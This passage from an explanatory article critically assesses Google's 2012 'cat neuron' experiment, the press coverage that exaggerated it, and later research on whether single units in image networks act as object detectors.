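| Best unit, untrained network | 66.0% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 67.1% | 71.0% | 67.2% |
| Best linear filter | 67.8% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Best result from K-means clustering | 68.5% | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, trained without normalisation layers | 69.3% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
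| Best unit, full network | 74.8% | 81.7% | 76.7% |

Some of these figures vary within the paper, but the differences are too small to matter. One table gives 74.6 percent for the cat unit and 76.8 percent for the body unit, and the text gives 67.2 percent for the best linear filter on cats.

The linear filters are simple templates. The team cut 100,000 random patches out of the training pictures, measured how closely each test picture resembled each patch, and kept the patch that best separated cats from other things. The cat unit beat this baseline by about 7 percentage points. K-means, a method that groups similar pictures, did only slightly better than the templates.

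The researchers trained the network without labels, but they needed 28,409 labelled pictures to find the cat unit and set its threshold. They also chose the category in advance. The experiment therefore identified the unit that best distinguished cat faces from random pictures, but it leaves open how someone who didn't start with cats in mind would describe that unit.

Picking the best of many units can make a result look better than it is, because some units will do well by luck. The effect is small here, since with 28,409 pictures, luck would raise the best score among a million equally good units by little more than one percentage point. The untrained network is a better check. The researchers searched it in the same way, and its best unit scored only 66.0 percent. The cat unit's advantage over that score must come from training.

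### Errors and false alarms

A classifier that always answered "no cat" would make 10,000 errors on the test set, one for each cat. The cat unit, with an accuracy of 74.8 percent, makes about 7,160 errors, which is 28 percent fewer. The face unit does better, making about 6,770 errors, compared with 13,026 for always answering "no face". The body unit makes about 8,620 errors.

Le and colleagues don't report how many of the cat unit's errors were missed cats and how many were false alarms. If the unit had a sensitivity of 60 percent, it would find 6,000 cats and miss 4,000. The remaining 3,160 or so errors would be false alarms, which is 17 percent of the 18,409 pictures without cats, so the specificity would be 83 percent.

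If the same unit were tested on 10,000 pictures, 100 of them showing cats, it would detect 60 of the cats and give about 1,700 false alarms on the other 9,900 pictures. Only about 3 percent of its detections would be correct.

This result depends on the assumed sensitivity, since the same accuracy is compatible with many combinations of misses and false alarms.

| Assumed sensitivity | False alarms in the test set | Specificity | Precision if 1% of pictures show cats |
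|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 160 | 99% | 26% |
| 40% | 1,160 | 94% | 6% |
| 60% | 3,160 | 83% | 3% |
| 80% | 5,160 | 72% | 3% |
| 100% | 7,160 | 61% | 3% |

The top row describes a unit that rarely gives a false alarm but misses most cats. Such a unit is possible, but the values in the middle of the table are more plausible. If the activations for cats and other pictures form two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 74.8 percent means their centres are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The best threshold then has a sensitivity of 53 percent and a specificity of 87 percent, and when cats are rare, about 4 percent of the alarms are correct.

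A higher threshold would not help much. On the same assumption, a threshold that only one in a thousand other pictures exceeds would detect about 3 percent of the cats, and nearly four in five detections would still be false.

Cats and faces often appear in fewer than 1 percent of images. Coates, Karpathy and Ng estimated in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* that far fewer than 0.1 percent of random patches from YouTube thumbnails contained a well-framed face. If 0.1 percent of patches contained a cat, a unit with 60 percent sensitivity and 83 percent specificity would be right in about one of every 300 detections.

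Much more selective units have the same problem. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied a unit that responds to monarch butterflies in AlexNet, a network trained on labelled pictures. At its best threshold, the unit's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.82, compared with 1.43 for the cat unit in the 60 percent example. But only 1,241 of the 721,536 pictures showed monarch butterflies, and nearly all the pictures above the threshold showed something else.

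The cat unit scored 74.8 percent on a test in which more than one picture in three showed a cat, so the score is little guide to how often the unit would be right elsewhere. This doesn't make the experiment a failure, because the team wasn't trying to build a cat detector for practical use.

### Pictures of what a unit prefers

The researchers also looked at which pictures activated their units most strongly, using two methods that have since become standard. One is to show a unit's top-activating examples from a dataset. The team printed the top 48 pictures from the test set for the face unit, and similar galleries for cats and bodies.

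A gallery of the pictures that activate a unit most strongly leaves out pictures of the same object that activate it weakly or not at all. Of the 60 pictures that activated AlexNet's butterfly unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so anyone looking at the gallery would call the unit a butterfly detector. But the other 1,182 pictures of monarchs ranked below those 60, and Gale and colleagues found that 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

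A gallery can also fit several descriptions equally well. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate it, but those three pictures fit "animals" as well as "pets". Someone has to see that the bear, monkey and flamingo don't activate the unit to know that "pets" is the right description. Similarly, a gallery of cat faces can't show whether the unit responds to cats, furry animals or round faces with dark eyes. Le's test set makes this harder to judge because more than a third of it was cat faces, which would dominate the gallery of any unit that responded to some feature of them.

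The other method, activation maximisation, does not depend on the pictures in a dataset. The computer starts with an image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

where f(x) is the unit's activation for the image x. The condition fixes the overall strength of the image, because otherwise the computer could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The result for the cat unit is a blurry image of a cat's face.

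This is striking because nobody gave the computer a picture of a cat to start from or told it to draw one. It's evidence that the unit's weights contain some of the layout of a cat's face. But the image shows only one pattern that strongly activates the unit. Le and colleagues warned that the procedure can get stuck at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would activate the unit more. They also warned that top-activating examples may reflect noise, and they used both methods because the two have different weaknesses. They concluded that the images confirm that the face unit "indeed learns the concept of faces", but neither method can show that much.

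Gale and colleagues later tested how well such images match what units respond to. Changing individual pixels often produces noise that people can't interpret, so the researchers used a newer method that draws the images with a second network trained to make them look realistic. They showed volunteers a panel of 100 images for each of thousands of AlexNet units and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5 percent of the units in the two hidden layers tested. For one of these units, everyone saw an object, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a dog, but the category with the highest average activation was computer monitors.

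### Changing the faces, and removing them

The team also tested whether the face unit still responded when a face changed position, size or angle. They shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces, and used ten series of photographs of heads turning from front to side. According to Le's slides, the shifts went up to 20 pixels, the sizes ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and the heads turned by up to 90 degrees. The researchers plotted the unit's average response and described it as robust to all these changes.

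Turning a head is the most interesting of these tests because the features of a face move relative to one another and some disappear, which a simple template would have trouble handling. But the test used only ten faces, and an average over ten can hide large differences between them. It also used no other objects. A unit that responded equally to everything would pass, so the test supports the claim about faces only in combination with the accuracy test. The researchers report no such tests for the cat or body units, although they write in their conclusion that "these neurons", meaning all three, capture such invariances.

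In another control, they used a face-detection program to find and remove every training picture with a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below the best linear filter's accuracy. This is the paper's best evidence that the network learned about faces from the faces in its training data rather than from general properties of photographs.

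But it doesn't account for the whole result. The retrained network still beat the untrained one, which scored 67.0 percent, and kept almost half of the original gain over always answering "no". Some of that may come from faces that the program missed, and some from general skills such as responding to rounded shapes. Removing the pictures also removed other things in them, such as bodies and rooms, and made the training set smaller. A network trained after removing the same number of random pictures would have shown how much this mattered, but the researchers report no such run. They also didn't repeat the experiment without cats, so the evidence that the cat unit became selective because of cats on YouTube is more indirect.

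### A repeat on three machines

In 2013, Coates, Huval and colleagues at Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia repeated the experiment in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They used graphics processors, which let them train a network of this size on just three machines in a few days. They followed the original design closely, with 10 million YouTube thumbnails and 1.8 billion weights. The repeat was not fully independent, because Andrew Ng worked on both papers and Le helped the group reproduce his results.

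Their best cat unit reached 73.0 percent, close to the original, and their best face unit did better than the original, at 88.2 percent. Cats were again the weakest of the three categories. In an untrained network, the best unit for each category was barely above the 64.7 percent for guessing, so training on unlabelled pictures seems to produce selective units reliably.

The group also trained a network with 11 billion weights to show that their system could handle much larger networks. To their surprise, the best cat unit fell to 69.4 percent, the best face unit to 86.5 percent and the best body unit from 80.2 to 74.5 percent. They suggested that networks of this size may need new algorithms or new methods of analysis. The larger network may have represented cats less well, or it may have spread the information over more units, which a search for the single best unit would miss.

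In their study of YouTube patches, Coates, Karpathy and Ng reached a similar result for faces by a different method. They grouped 57 million small greyscale patches into clusters and built 150,000 units from those clusters. They scored detectors by the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold, rather than by accuracy. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of faces in the test set. Their best unit scored 86 percent, compared with 77 percent for a simple linear detector trained on labelled faces.

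This measure is better than accuracy for rare things, because it doesn't count the pictures without faces to which a unit correctly doesn't respond. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions of units, for example by deleting half of the correct labels and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including the area under the precision curve but not accuracy.

### The cat unit and the five claims

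The evidence is strongest for selectivity. On average, the cat unit responds more to cat faces than to random pictures, and much of this difference comes from training. However, the cat pictures came from a different collection than the others, so the unit may have been responding partly to differences in framing. The test for bodies largely avoids this problem because both kinds of picture came from the same collection, and the body unit did slightly better than the cat unit. A stronger test for cats would have included many close-ups of dogs, foxes and rabbits.

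The paper's wording about detection becomes stronger as it goes on. In the abstract, the researchers describe the network as "sensitive to" cat faces, which the measurements support. In the conclusion, they write that the units "function as detectors", which is hard to reconcile with 7,160 errors on a set with 10,000 cats. However, "detector" was a common word for such units in computer vision, and the researchers printed the accuracy next to the baseline, so careful readers could see what they meant.

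The researchers did not test the cat unit's causal role by switching it off. It's not obvious what effect they should have looked for, since the network's task was to rebuild its input, not to label it. Removing the unit could have made the network worse at rebuilding pictures of cats, but they report no such measurement.

The researchers also didn't test whether the cat unit was the only one that detected cats. They give only the best score for each category, so a reader can't tell whether the second-best cat unit reached 74 percent or 67 percent. There may well have been other cat units, because a top unit receives input from only part of the frame and the network did not share weights between positions. A different unit would have had to detect a cat in another corner. The paper also contains no results for the cat unit on human faces, or for the face unit on cats, so the two may respond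 to many of the same pictures.

The search for a cat neuron considered only single units. The researchers compared the cat unit with pixel templates and other learning methods, but not with weighted combinations of units in the same layer, which might have separated cats from other things much better. To recognise thousands of kinds of objects in ImageNet, they added classifiers that each used a weighted combination of the units in the top layer.

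## How the press reported the cat neuron

The press began covering the experiment in the last week of June 2012, when the team presented it at a machine learning conference in Edinburgh. Much of the coverage drew on John Markoff's article in the New York Times and on a Google blog post by two members of the team, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012). The blog Why Evolution Is True quoted Markoff's article at length. Journalists introduced some of the errors in the coverage, but several of its boldest phrases came from the researchers.

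### Who looked for cats

After finding the face unit, the researchers looked for one that responded to cats. Markoff instead attributed the search to the network, writing that "Google's brain", presented with 10 million images from YouTube, did what millions of people do there and "looked for cats".

"The point wasn't to find a cat," Andrew Ng told Audie Cornish of NPR in an interview that appears in WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012). He explained that the team guessed cats would be common in the videos and then checked whether any unit detected them.

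Other outlets repeated Markoff's joke as if it described the experiment. Owano's *Google team* (2012), in Phys.org, reported that Google's brain had looked for cats, as did Clark's *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, in Wired. The Week's *Did Google just give birth to artificial intelligence?* reported that cats were the first thing the machine trained itself to look for.

The experiment can't show that cats were especially prominent in what the network learned from YouTube, because the researchers reported tests for only three categories, and the cat unit was the least accurate of the three. Ng told NPR he was sure the network had learned "tons of other things", but the paper has no measurements of them.

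Many stories also described the network as watching videos. Marketplace (2012) wrote of a "robobrain" that watched YouTube "all day", and Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* mentioned 10 million videos. The network received one still picture from each video, so it could not learn from how a cat's appearance changes as it moves. The mistake began with the researchers. Ng told NPR that they "had it watch video for a while", and the Google post described the idea of showing the network "YouTube video for a week", though it also mentioned still frames.

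### "It basically invented the concept of a cat"

The most repeated sentence in the coverage came from Jeff Dean, who told the Times, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Clark, The Week, the technology site Datamation and Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* all quoted it. Marketplace stated it as fact, without mentioning Dean.

In the Times, Dean added, "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats." None of these five outlets included that sentence, although it changes the meaning of the first. The researchers had tested the unit on pictures of cats' faces, and Dean suggested that other units might respond to cats seen from the side. A concept of a cat would have to connect those views. The Halle Berry unit responded to photographs of her, a drawing of her and her written name, but nobody tested whether anything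 in Google's network connected a cat's face with the rest of the animal.

Dean's remark went only slightly beyond the paper. Le and colleagues wrote that the network learns "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies", without defining "concept". This is narrower than Dean's remark because it refers to cat faces rather than cats, but it is the same kind of claim.

Ng made a stronger claim on NPR, saying that the team had looked for and found a unit that would respond strongly "only to a picture of a cat". The paper's results rule this out, because the unit's accuracy was 74.8 percent on a test where always answering "no" scored 64.8 percent. The main text of the Google post was more careful. Dean and Ng wrote there that a unit had learned to "respond strongly" to pictures of cats, though the caption under the picture said that it had "learned to detect cats".

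To her credit, Clark printed the accuracy of all three units, but she left out the 64.8 percent baseline, so readers couldn't tell how modest the cat unit's score was. She also wrote that the network still identified objects on "backgrounds designed to disorientate", but the paper describes no such test. She may have misunderstood "distractors", the paper's term for the pictures without cats or faces.

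Dean and Ng were right that nobody had given the network a picture labelled as a cat. But the BBC, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, said that after three days the network "could spot a cat". This is misleading because the network had no output that meant "cat", and the researchers needed labelled pictures to find a unit that could serve as one.

The blurry cat's face that accompanied many stories caused further confusion. Markoff wrote that the Google brain had "assembled a dreamlike digital image of a cat". The Week wrote that the machine had "burned" the image "into its mind". The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *I See Cats*, correctly guessed that the picture was not a photograph from the internet, but thought that it had "emerged in the mind of the AI". The researchers had computed the image after training, by activation maximisation, and the network had neither drawn nor stored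 it. This method produces an image for any unit, including one that responds to nothing a person could name. X, the Google laboratory where the project began, later called such images neural net "dreams" in its own account.

### Brains and grandmothers

The comparison with the brain also started at Google. Dean and Ng put "brain simulations" in the title of their post and asked what a "newborn brain" would learn from YouTube. But they put "newborn brain" in quotation marks, called the question informal, and said there was no accepted way to compare artificial networks with brains. They gave a very rough comparison, writing that an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, about 100,000 times as many as their network. This contradicts the paper, which puts the ratio at a million for the visual cortex alone.

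News coverage left out most of these caveats. *Google teaching computers to mimic human brain*, a story on the Inquirer's technology site, repeated the phrase "newborn brain" and the detail about the week of YouTube. BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* described computers "wired up like a brain". Smithsonian Magazine said the project's aim was "simulating the human brain". Clark called the network "one of the world's most advanced brain simulators" and compared it with an IBM system that she said had replicated a billion neurons. But Google's researchers were trying to improve machine learning, and they did not compare their units with recordings from any brain.

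Ng had told the Times it was a "loose and frankly awful analogy" to say the network's numerical parameters correspond to synapses, the connections between brain cells. Owano included this warning, but only after reporting that the network had turned out to be a "cybernetic cousin" of the visual cortex. On NPR, Ng himself spoke of "a little simulated baby brain, if you will".

The link to grandmother cells also came from the paper, not from journalists. In the first paragraph, Le and colleagues named "grandmother neurons" as their inspiration and called the idea a conjecture. The BBC was also cautious, writing that some neuroscientists "speculate" about parts of the visual system that recognise a person's grandmother or their cat. Clark called the results "remarkably similar" to the theory, but described a grandmother cell as one that responds to any "significant sound or sight", which leaves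 out the central idea that it responds to one particular thing.

Markoff wrote that the network "appeared to closely mirror" theories in which individual neurons learn to detect significant objects. The Week went further, writing that the result "seems to confirm the idea". But the researchers had built some of the resemblance into the network. Its alternating filtering and pooling layers follow earlier models of vision, and the paper notes that some scientists believe the brain is arranged similarly. The experiment supports the paper's more limited suggestion that selective cells in the brain might develop without labels.

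### "Roughly doubling" the accuracy

Markoff wrote that the simulation did far better than any earlier effort, "roughly doubling" accuracy in recognising objects from a list of 20,000. This figure comes from a separate experiment that did not involve the cat unit.

For that experiment, Le and colleagues first pretrained a network, without labels, on pictures from both YouTube and ImageNet. They then added a classifier for each ImageNet category, trained these classifiers on labelled pictures, and used the labels to adjust the weights of the whole network. The larger of their two datasets had about 14 million labelled pictures, and they used half for training and half for testing. As a control, they trained the same network with labels alone, starting from random weights.

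| | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, pretraining and labels | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The increase from 9.3 to 15.8 percent is a relative improvement of 70 percent, so "roughly doubling" overstates it. More importantly, the network trained with labels alone had already reached 13.6 percent, so pretraining on unlabelled pictures added only 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points, about a third of the gain that the newspapers reported. Pretraining mattered more on the smaller dataset, where the network trained with labels alone did slightly worse than the best earlier result.

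The Google post reported the 70 percent figure correctly and mentioned that the team had also used labelled data. But Dean and Ng wrote that they achieved the improvement "by taking advantage of the vast amounts of unlabeled data" on the web. They did not mention that most of the gain remained when the team left out the unlabelled data. The paper's abstract similarly presents the 15.8 percent as the result of starting with the "learned features". The result without unlabelled data appears only in a table near the end of the paper.

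As the story spread, reports merged the two experiments into one. Clark wrote that the network began to recognise cats "after being presented with a list of 20,000 different items", and Marketplace used nearly the same sentence. Datamation reported that the network had taught itself to recognise cats "and 19,999 other items" with "surprising accuracy", although the network was wrong about five pictures out of six. The Week described a test on 20,000 pictures, in which the machine picked out cats with "70 percent more accuracy than previous efforts".

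A later account, Holloway's *Google Brain*, credits the system with recognising "cats and around 3,000 other objects". That number is probably 15.8 percent of 20,000 categories, which is 3,160. But 15.8 percent is the share of test pictures the network labelled correctly, not the share of categories it had learned.

Some readers made the opposite mistake. A commenter on Why Evolution Is True wrote that an accuracy of 15.8 percent meant "doesn't work at all". With 22,000 categories, random guessing would be right less than 0.005 percent of the time, so the network did thousands of times better than chance. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post by a Google employee on the blog Educating Silicon, said more fairly that the system still failed 85 percent of the time, but on a very hard test.

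### Corrections from readers and researchers

Some corrections appeared within days. On 26 June, Jacobs (2012) rewrote the Times's sentence that the network "taught itself to recognize cats". In his version, the researchers say that the image-recognition software they wrote worked much better than they had expected. He blames both technologists and journalists for promoting such stories to readers too awed to ask what "taught itself" means. His version makes clear who did the work, but it doesn't mention that the software learned without labels, which was the new part of the result.

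Three days later, a blogger whom the Australian broadcaster ABC had interviewed about the experiment posted a correction on Computational Intelligence (2012). According to the blogger, the network had formed "prototypes" of cats, faces and bodies but still didn't know what a cat was. This usefully answers Dean's remark about the concept of a cat. But the blogger also wrote that the network "did not learn to recognise" cats, which is too strong if recognising means only responding more to cats than to other things. The post also gave the number of neurons as a billion, whereas the paper reports a billion connections.

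Educating Silicon was far more enthusiastic but, unlike most of the news stories, explained that the face unit was a by-product of compression. Its author thought the paper's main lesson was that computing power had become the limiting factor in machine learning. He also found it "embarrassing" that programs with near-record scores at reading handwritten digits failed completely if someone inverted the colours.

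Others thought the result was less new than it seemed. Scaruffi, in *Opinions on Science*, called it impressive but saw "no major conceptual breakthrough", and a commenter on Why Evolution Is True pointed out that Teuvo Kohonen had published in 1982 a network that learned without labels. The paper builds on earlier methods and attributes its success largely to scale. Ng told NPR that such networks consistently perform better as they get bigger. However, the cat unit in his group's much larger 2013 network was worse than the original.

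### Journalists or their sources

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues in Cardiff studied where exaggeration in health news begins in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, and looked for three kinds: stronger advice to readers, stronger claims about causes when the study had found only a correlation, and claims about people when the study was on animals or cells.

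Between 33 and 40 percent of the press releases contained such exaggerations, depending on the kind. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows what share of news stories exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

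| Kind of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causes | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| People, from animal or cell studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Both studies found nearly the same pattern for causal claims and claims about people. News stories rarely exaggerated them unless the press release had. The pattern for advice did not replicate. Bratton and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to their definition of exaggeration, which includes even a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate if it isn't in the paper. A Dutch study of 129 press releases also found a strong link between exaggeration in press releases and in the news.

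These studies are observational, so they can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. A striking result might tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. Exaggerating also seems to bring universities little benefit, since neither British study found that exaggerated press releases attracted significantly more coverage, although in the Dutch study they attracted about 1.5 times as much.

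Coverage of the cat neuron partly fits this pattern. Google's post served as a press release, and news stories took the "newborn brain" and the week of YouTube from it. Dean and Ng made other strong claims in interviews. But journalists added the claim that the network "looked for cats", the 19,999 other items and the 70 percent improvement at picking out cats, none of which appears in the paper or the post.

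The Cardiff method would miss some of the overstatement in this case because it measures exaggeration against the scientific paper. A journalist who wrote that the network had learned the concept of a cat's face would not be counted as exaggerating, because Le and colleagues had written the same. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably too low because papers can exaggerate too.

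The physician and writer Ben Goldacre has suggested treating press releases as part of the scientific publication, with references, and holding authors to account for exaggerated claims in them, according to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*. Under such a rule, other researchers could have asked Dean and Ng to correct their explanation of the 70 percent gain.

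The Cardiff studies cover only health-related research. For stories about single neurons, the evidence is individual examples like this one, which can show where a phrase came from but not how often such stories overstate the research.

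## Object detectors inside image classifiers

Google's cat unit came from a network trained without labels. Most image networks of the 2010s learned from labelled pictures, and their last layer had one unit for each label. A unit in that layer responds to dogs because it is trained to. The hidden layers, between the input and the output, are more interesting because their units are not assigned to particular things during training. From 2014 on, several groups reported units in these layers that detected lamps, dogs or faces. Other researchers doubted that the units detected anything reliably, or that single units were the right thing to study.

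### Lamps in a network trained on rooms

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two convolutional neural networks (CNNs) of the same design. A CNN applies the same weights at every position in a picture. One network had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them.

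The researchers first checked whether the scene network relied on objects. They took pictures that it classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the region that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the picture wrong. The bed was among the last things left in 87 percent of the bedroom pictures, as were paintings in 81 percent of the art gallery pictures. This is good evidence about the network as a whole, but the test didn't examine single units.

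For each unit, the researchers then found which of about 200,000 pictures activated it most. To find which part of a picture activated the unit, they covered the picture with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and noted where the activation changed. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each unit's 60 top-activating pictures, cropped to the parts that activated it, named what they had in common, and marked those that didn't fit. The share that did fit was the unit's precision, and about 60 percent of the units in each layer scored above 75 percent.

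The last convolutional layer had 256 units. In the scene network, 15 of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with a different type of lamp for each of the six. In the object network, 15 units responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's categories. The number of units the scene network had for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for distinguishing scenes (0.84) than with how often it appeared in pictures (0.54). Training for scenes therefore seems to have shaped these units.

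The top 60 pictures don't show the lamps that a unit missed, and the workers chose the name after seeing the pictures. Zhou and colleagues also tested units on 8,220 pictures in which people had outlined every object, and reported that many units located their objects well. They noted that 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and that they could not rule out other kinds of representation working alongside the object units.

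### A toolbox for looking at units

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced a free program that displays the activation of every unit in a network as it processes images from a webcam. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet and had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, none of which is "face". Yet one unit in its fifth layer responded to the faces of people, lions and a cat. Users could move in front of the camera and see that the unit still responded when the size, pose or lighting of their face changed. The researchers had expected distributed representations, but they wrote that some layers seemed "surprisingly local", with detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces.

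Testing units this way can reveal responses that are missing from a gallery of top pictures. The nine pictures that most strongly activated another unit in the same layer all showed dogs' faces, but on the webcam the unit also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Yosinski and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at the top nine pictures would miss this.

The program also included images made by activation maximisation. To avoid the unreadable noise that simply changing pixels often produces, the researchers alternated between two operations:

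x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

The term ∂a/∂x measures how each pixel affects the unit's activation a, and η sets the step size. The function r then makes the image a little more natural, for example by blurring it or shrinking its largest pixel values. The result is a compromise between what activates the unit and what people can recognise. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes such corrections as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the image.

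How much this matters depends on r. A blur contains no information about dogs, so if a dog's face appears, its shape must come from the classifier. But the image-drawing network that Gale and colleagues used could itself supply parts of the dog.

The toolbox drew some press coverage. Vice's *This Is What Actually Happens When a Computer 'Dreams'* presented it as a way to see inside a network "neuron by neuron", and told readers they could pick one neuron and see what it was "looking" for. The article put "looking" in quotation marks and said the network was not dreaming. But it left out the unit that responded to both dogs and flowers, an example that would have helped readers understand why a neuron may not respond to just one kind of thing.

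Google wrote in its 2018 blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that its visualisation techniques could show "what individual neurons in a network do". But what a unit does also depends on its weaker responses and on how later layers use its output, which the resulting images don't show.

### Network Dissection step by step

Asking people to name units is slow, and different people may name them differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a calculation that gives every unit in every network a score on the same scale. It has five steps:

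1. Assemble a labelled image set. The team merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "black", "leg" and "cat".
2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's map of activations for each one. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
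3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept. Divide this by the number of pixels that are marked, labelled or both. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if that score is above 0.04.

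Suppose the pictures contain 10 million pixels in total, 30,000 of which belong to lamps. A unit marks 0.5 percent of all pixels, or 50,000, and 3,100 of these are on lamps. Then

IoU = 3,100 / (50,000 + 30,000 − 3,100) = 3,100 / 76,900 ≈ 0.0403

The unit just qualifies as a lamp detector, although only 6 percent of the pixels it marks belong to lamps and it misses about 90 percent of the lamp pixels.

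The cut-off has some basis, because a score of 0.04 requires about 20 times as much overlap as chance would produce. If the unit marked 50,000 pixels at random, about 150 of them would be on lamps, for a score of 0.002. The method also makes high scores hard to reach, because every unit marks about the same area. If a concept covers 15 percent of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5 percent can't score above 0.033, even if every marked pixel is correct. Enlarging a coarse map also blurs its edges, so a unit that responds to a lamp can also mark much of the wall behind it.

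Bau and colleagues wrote that the cut-off didn't affect their conclusions, because changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That justifies using the score to compare networks, but not calling a unit that scores 0.04 a "detector".

They also compared the automatic labels with human judgement. Raters looked at 15 highlighted patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and said whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For these units, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

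Sometimes the program and a person described the same unit differently, and both descriptions fit its strongest responses. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Giving each unit only its best label also leaves out other things it responds to. In GoogLeNet, another image network, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and a second responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

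The method is most informative when it compares networks. AlexNet had more distinct detectors after training on scenes than after training on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, since its input contained no colour. The units a network develops seem to depend on its task, as Zhou and colleagues had found for the objects in scenes.

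### Random directions

All this work assumes that single units are worth labelling in the first place. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already questioned that assumption. Write φ(x) for the list of a layer's activations for picture x. Instead of looking for the pictures that maximise one entry in this list, Szegedy and colleagues chose a direction v with random weights and looked for the pictures that maximised the weighted sum

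⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

The researchers compared single units with random directions in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The pictures that scored highest along a random direction had as much in common as those that scored highest for a single unit. One random direction in the digit network seemed to pick out twos with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

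If Szegedy and colleagues were right, labelling a unit would be no more informative than labelling a random mixture of units. But their evidence was a few rows of pictures for readers to compare by eye. They did not count how many mixtures looked meaningful or ask independent raters to judge them.

Bau and colleagues put the idea to a numerical test by rotating the axes of a layer. A layer with two units shows how this works. Suppose unit 1 responds only to lamps and unit 2 only to dogs, and replace their activations a₁ and a₂ with

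b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

A lamp that gave activations of 1 and 0 now gives 0.71 and −0.71, and a dog that gave 0 and 1 now gives 0.71 and 0.71. Both have the same value on the first new axis, so that axis alone doesn't distinguish a lamp from a dog. But the rotation loses no information, because the old activations can be computed from the new ones, for example with a₁ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2. A network that undid the rotation before its next layer would produce the same outputs as the original.

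The team applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. They then ran Network Dissection on the new axes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. If all directions were equally interpretable, the rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, concludes that the units are significantly more interpretable than expected for an arbitrary set of axes.

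The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests, and a direction can pass one and fail the other. Suppose unit 1 in the example reaches an activation of 10 for the clearest lamps, and unit 2 reaches 6 for the clearest dogs. On the mixed axis b₁, the clearest lamps score 7.1 and the clearest dogs 4.2. The top-activating examples are all lamps, so b₁ looks just as interpretable as unit 1. But if the threshold is low enough to include the dogs, b₁ marks both dogs and lamps, and its overlap with either concept falls.

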